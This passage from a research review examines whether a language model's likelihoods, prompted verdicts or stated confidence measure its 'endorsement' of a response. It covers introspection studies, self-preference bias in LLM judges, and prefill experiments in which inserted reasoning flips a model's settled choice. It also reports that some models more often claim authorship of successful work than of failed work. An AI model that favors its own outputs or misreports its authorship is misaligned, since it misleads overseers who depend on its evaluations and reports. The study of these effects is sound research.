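½ × (log [P("1" | p₁) / P("2" | p₁)] + log [P("2" | p₂) / P("1" | p₂)]).

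The average cancels any bias toward one number. If a model favors "1" by 2 nats regardless of the sentences, and favors S₁ by 0.5 nats, the two terms are 2.5 and −1.5, which average 0.5.

Song and colleagues then correlated each model's prompted preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own, on 294 pairs that were not too easy. Both methods identified the grammatical sentence well above chance, but the correlation between them never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's answers correlated no more strongly with its own probabilities than with those of its near twins or other models in its family. The correlation was significantly weaker only with models from other families, and the difference was just 0.03. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a passage, gave the same result, even with nonsense text that has no right answer.

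The researchers looked for a jump in the correlation between answers and scores when a model is paired with itself, beyond what similarity between models would predict. But introspection need not produce such a jump. Suppose a model's answers are its own scores plus unrelated noise, and correlate with those scores at 0.25. Their correlation with another model's scores is then 0.25 times the correlation between the two models' scores, which gives 0.24 for a near twin at 0.95 and 0.15 for a more distant model at 0.6. The model's own result of 0.25 lies on the same line, so there is no jump even though its answers come from its own scores.

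With similarity between models held constant, a model's answers followed the probabilities of models from other families better than its own, by 0.05. This counts against introspection and is more consistent with answers that draw on knowledge the models share. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently.

The result has limited bearing on endorsement, because "Is this sentence grammatical?" is a question about the sentence, and a model can answer it well without access to its own probabilities. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions a philosophical account on which people answer "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. If models do something similar, a model's verdict can be a good judgment of the response even when it poorly reflects the response's likelihood.

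Asking the model is sometimes the better measure. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether models know which word in a sentence should carry the stress. For example, the reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?" should be "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, marked the stress in eight common ways, such as capitals or boldface, and tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters.

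Every model assigned the right sentence a higher string probability more often than chance, and for the small models this method was more accurate than prompting. But the larger Gemma 4 models did far better when asked to choose between the two sentences. The largest chose correctly 95.3% of the time with one of the prompts.

Pasternak attributes this to models seldom marking stress without a reason in the conversation, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison between them noisy. Forced choice includes the sentences in the question, so it no longer matters how rarely the model would write them. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of punctuation. String probability lost more accuracy than forced choice did, and forced choice was significantly better in 12 of 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5. The uppercase variable names in Rodriguez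 and colleagues' programming test had a similar effect, since they made correct code improbable without making it wrong.

Pasternak compares string probability to producing language and prompting to understanding it, and argues that both are real parts of a model's knowledge. But prompts that showed one sentence at a time and asked for "Yes" or "No" did worst, and their accuracy was close to chance with the random markers. That format is the closest to endorsement as defined here. A model that sees only one sentence has to infer what kind of fault to look for, and Pasternak notes that better prompts might help.

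### Whether likelihood leaks into the verdict

Developers often use language models to grade or compare responses. If a model favors text because it assigns that text a high likelihood, its verdict is partly another measure of likelihood. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this likelihood bias and reports that it was strong in two tasks, describing data in words and correcting grammar. Adding highly biased cases to the prompt as worked examples reduced the bias.

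Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the same idea to explain self-preference, judges' tendency to favor their own responses. They took conversations in which people had chosen the better of two responses and sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity, which falls as the mean log-probability rises. Most of the six open-weight judges favored the response with the lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. When the perplexity difference was the same, most judges chose in much the same way whether or not they had written one of the responses. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that models favor their own text because it is familiar.

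However, they sorted the pairs by perplexity alone. Long responses tend to have higher mean log-probabilities, and judges tend to favor long responses, so the apparent preference for predictable text could partly be a preference for length. The researchers also had no perplexity values for GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference, so they couldn't test their explanation on it.

GPT-4's bias toward its own responses is smaller than it looks. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 pairs and the other model's in 278. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the first group of pairs but only 42.5% of the second, and Wataoka and colleagues report the gap, 0.52, as its self-preference bias. But GPT-4 disagreed with people in both directions, choosing its own response in 160 pairs where they preferred the other model's, and the other model's in 108 pairs where they preferred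 GPT-4's. Overall, GPT-4 chose its own response in 89.9% of pairs, and people chose GPT-4's response in 87.6%.

Later studies suggest that predictability explains only part of what judges prefer. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge chose between answers in English and Chinese. Its preference had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity, which accounts for at most 16% of the variance. At the same perplexity difference, an English answer did better against a Chinese answer than against another English one.

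*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' own outputs with other models' outputs, using only the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. Its measure of unearned credit for a judge's own work, a ratio where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 on a programming benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge who wrote a text changes the score the judge gives it. The text is identical, so its familiarity can't explain the change.

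Self-preference can also reflect real quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges on math, factual and programming questions with checkable answers, and found that models that answered more accurately also judged more accurately. On math problems where exactly one of the two responses was right, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own response, that response was right about 97% of the time. But when its own response was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time.

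Whatever led a model to a wrong answer is likely to make the answer look right when the model judges it, so that 86% need not reflect a bias toward its own writing. The model's likelihood and its verdict then both favor the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues found that letting judges reason at length before the verdict made them less likely to favor their own wrong answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a control to separate self-preference from ordinary error. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points higher the probability was for the judge's own answer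 than for the substitute.

| Judge | Test | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | reading comprehension | 35.3% | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | helpfulness | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | helpfulness | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | helpfulness | 43.5% | +22.9 |

Most of the apparent self-preference disappears for three of these judges, and about half remains for the other two. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, only 51% of the results stayed statistically significant. The rest could come from judges that are uncertain on hard questions and would pick another model's wrong answer about as often as their own.

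### Text that a model disowns

Compared with asking a model whether a text is correct, asking whether it meant to write the text should come closer to asking about the text's likelihood. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and replaced the answer with a random word. In the next turn, Lindsey asked the models whether they had meant to say that word, and they typically called it an accident.

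Lindsey then repeated the trials while adding the internal pattern that represents the random word to the model's activations as it read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and it sometimes made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the answer had no similar effect. The written conversation was the same in all these trials, so the model's report must have depended partly on what its activations contained before the answer appeared.

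In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) traced a similar mechanism in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone else had supplied that opening. For five topics where it reliably noticed, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those from a question about the prefilled topic, such as haggis. The reply was unchanged, but the probability dropped below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

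To find out whether surprise was responsible, G. and Lindsey split the effect of the overwriting into two parts. One part lay along the directions in which the model represents how uncertain its predictions are and how unexpected the latest token was. Applying that part alone did not change the verdict, while applying only the rest reproduced the whole change. So the report seems to come from comparing the text with a stored intention rather than from the model's internal signal of improbability. Intended output and probable output therefore differ even inside the model. Disowning text is also different from rejecting it, since a paragraph about haggis is a good answer to the question.

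In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and then inserted text in the model's turn that argued for the option it had not chosen. They measured whether the model recognized the text as foreign and, separately, whether it returned to its original choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was placed, and never disowned text it had written itself.

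Whether a model called the text foreign was almost unrelated to whether it changed course, with a correlation of 0.08 across models and conditions. Differences in style mainly affected the first reaction, and conflict with the model's preference mainly affected the second. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were also more likely to claim authorship of work that had succeeded than of work that had failed. Whether a model says it wrote something is therefore weak evidence of whether it agrees with it.

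Most attempts to replicate Lindsey's work concern another experiment, in which a model has to notice and name a concept that researchers add to its activations. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, reproduced the original 20% success rate with a small Llama model. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports no successes in 400 trials with a much larger one. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that giving models background information about introspection lowered the accuracy of Llama-70B from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

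Even when a model correctly detects tampering, it may not be introspecting. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed a model toward a concept, and four open-weight models often wrongly reported that someone had tampered with their activations. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. The same doubt applies to Lindsey's results on disowned words, but less to G. and Lindsey's results, where the verdict depended on whether the stored topic matched the reply.

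### Answer options, written answers and stated confidence

Researchers who survey a model's opinions often read them from the probabilities of the answer options, as the validator log-odds does with "Yes" and "No". This can mislead when the model usually wouldn't begin its reply with an option. Suppose a question offers A and B, and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.02 as the first token and "B" 0.01. These probabilities favor A two to one, but 97% of replies begin some other way, and if most of those argue for B, the model's written opinion is B.

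Song and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reporting that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models do not match their text answers. To reduce this mismatch, Song and colleagues placed "My answer is" before the position where they measured the options' probabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues' check that most of the probability falls on "Yes" and "No" serves the same purpose. Neither method accounts for a model that would change its answer while reasoning, as the judges in Chen, Wei and colleagues' tests sometimes did.

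Written opinions are not necessarily more stable. To build their test, Mahajan and colleagues put 1,527 either-or questions to 22 models in seven wordings each and, for each model, kept only the questions on which it always chose the same option. Only 8 models had at least 327 such questions, so the other 14 answered fewer than 22% of the questions consistently. Coin flips would have been consistent on 1.6%, so the answers weren't random, but most of the models had few settled preferences on such trivial questions.

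Inserted text could change even the settled preferences. When the text was reasoning that led toward the other option, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its original choice or hedged in 48.6% of cases. In the other 51.4%, it ended up supporting an option it had turned down in all seven wordings.

A model's stated confidence is its verdict on an answer, expressed on a scale. The comparisons described earlier show that whether stated confidence or likelihood is the better guide to correctness depends on the model and the prompt. They don't show how closely the two scores agree, because two scores can have the same AUROC and still be high for different answers. Earlier work on a Claude model, described by Lindsey, gives some reason to expect them to diverge. In that model, the mechanism that signals whether the model knows of a person appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve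 facts about that person. A model could then state high confidence because a name is familiar, even if it spreads its probability over several answers.

### Which measure should count

The case for treating the model's verdict as its endorsement is that the verdict directly addresses whether the model approves of the response. The model doesn't need access to its own likelihoods to judge a response, so the failure of introspection tests is no objection. A verdict also remains usable when the response is correct but oddly written, as in Pasternak's experiment. However, changing the prompt, adding a label that names the author, or inserting a paragraph of reasoning can each change the verdict, and the definition doesn't specify which verdict to prefer.

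A model's probabilities depend on the prompt, and they reveal what it has learned about which text is likely to come next. They look more solid than its answers because anyone with the model's parameters can calculate them without choosing a question. For small models that handle questions badly, they may be the only usable evidence of what the model has learned. Hu and Levy favor direct probabilities for measuring grammar and word prediction, where knowledge of likely text is the object of study. It doesn't follow that a model endorses the likelier of two answers to a factual question.

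On a stricter view, neither measure should be accepted until different methods and rewordings give the same result. This is a reasonable requirement for the verdict, which a researcher can check by reversing the order of the options, rephrasing the question, hiding who wrote the response, and comparing the option probabilities with a written answer. Requiring likelihood to agree as well would be a mistake, because even the ideally consistent agent described earlier accepts "oganesson" as a noble gas but almost never names it. If judges partly favor predictable text, agreement between likelihood and verdict is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because fluency could raise both.

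The most defensible measure of endorsement is therefore a verdict that stays the same under these changes. Such a verdict won't always exist. If a model accepts a response under one wording of the question and rejects it under another, it has no stable endorsement to measure, even if it assigns the response a high likelihood.
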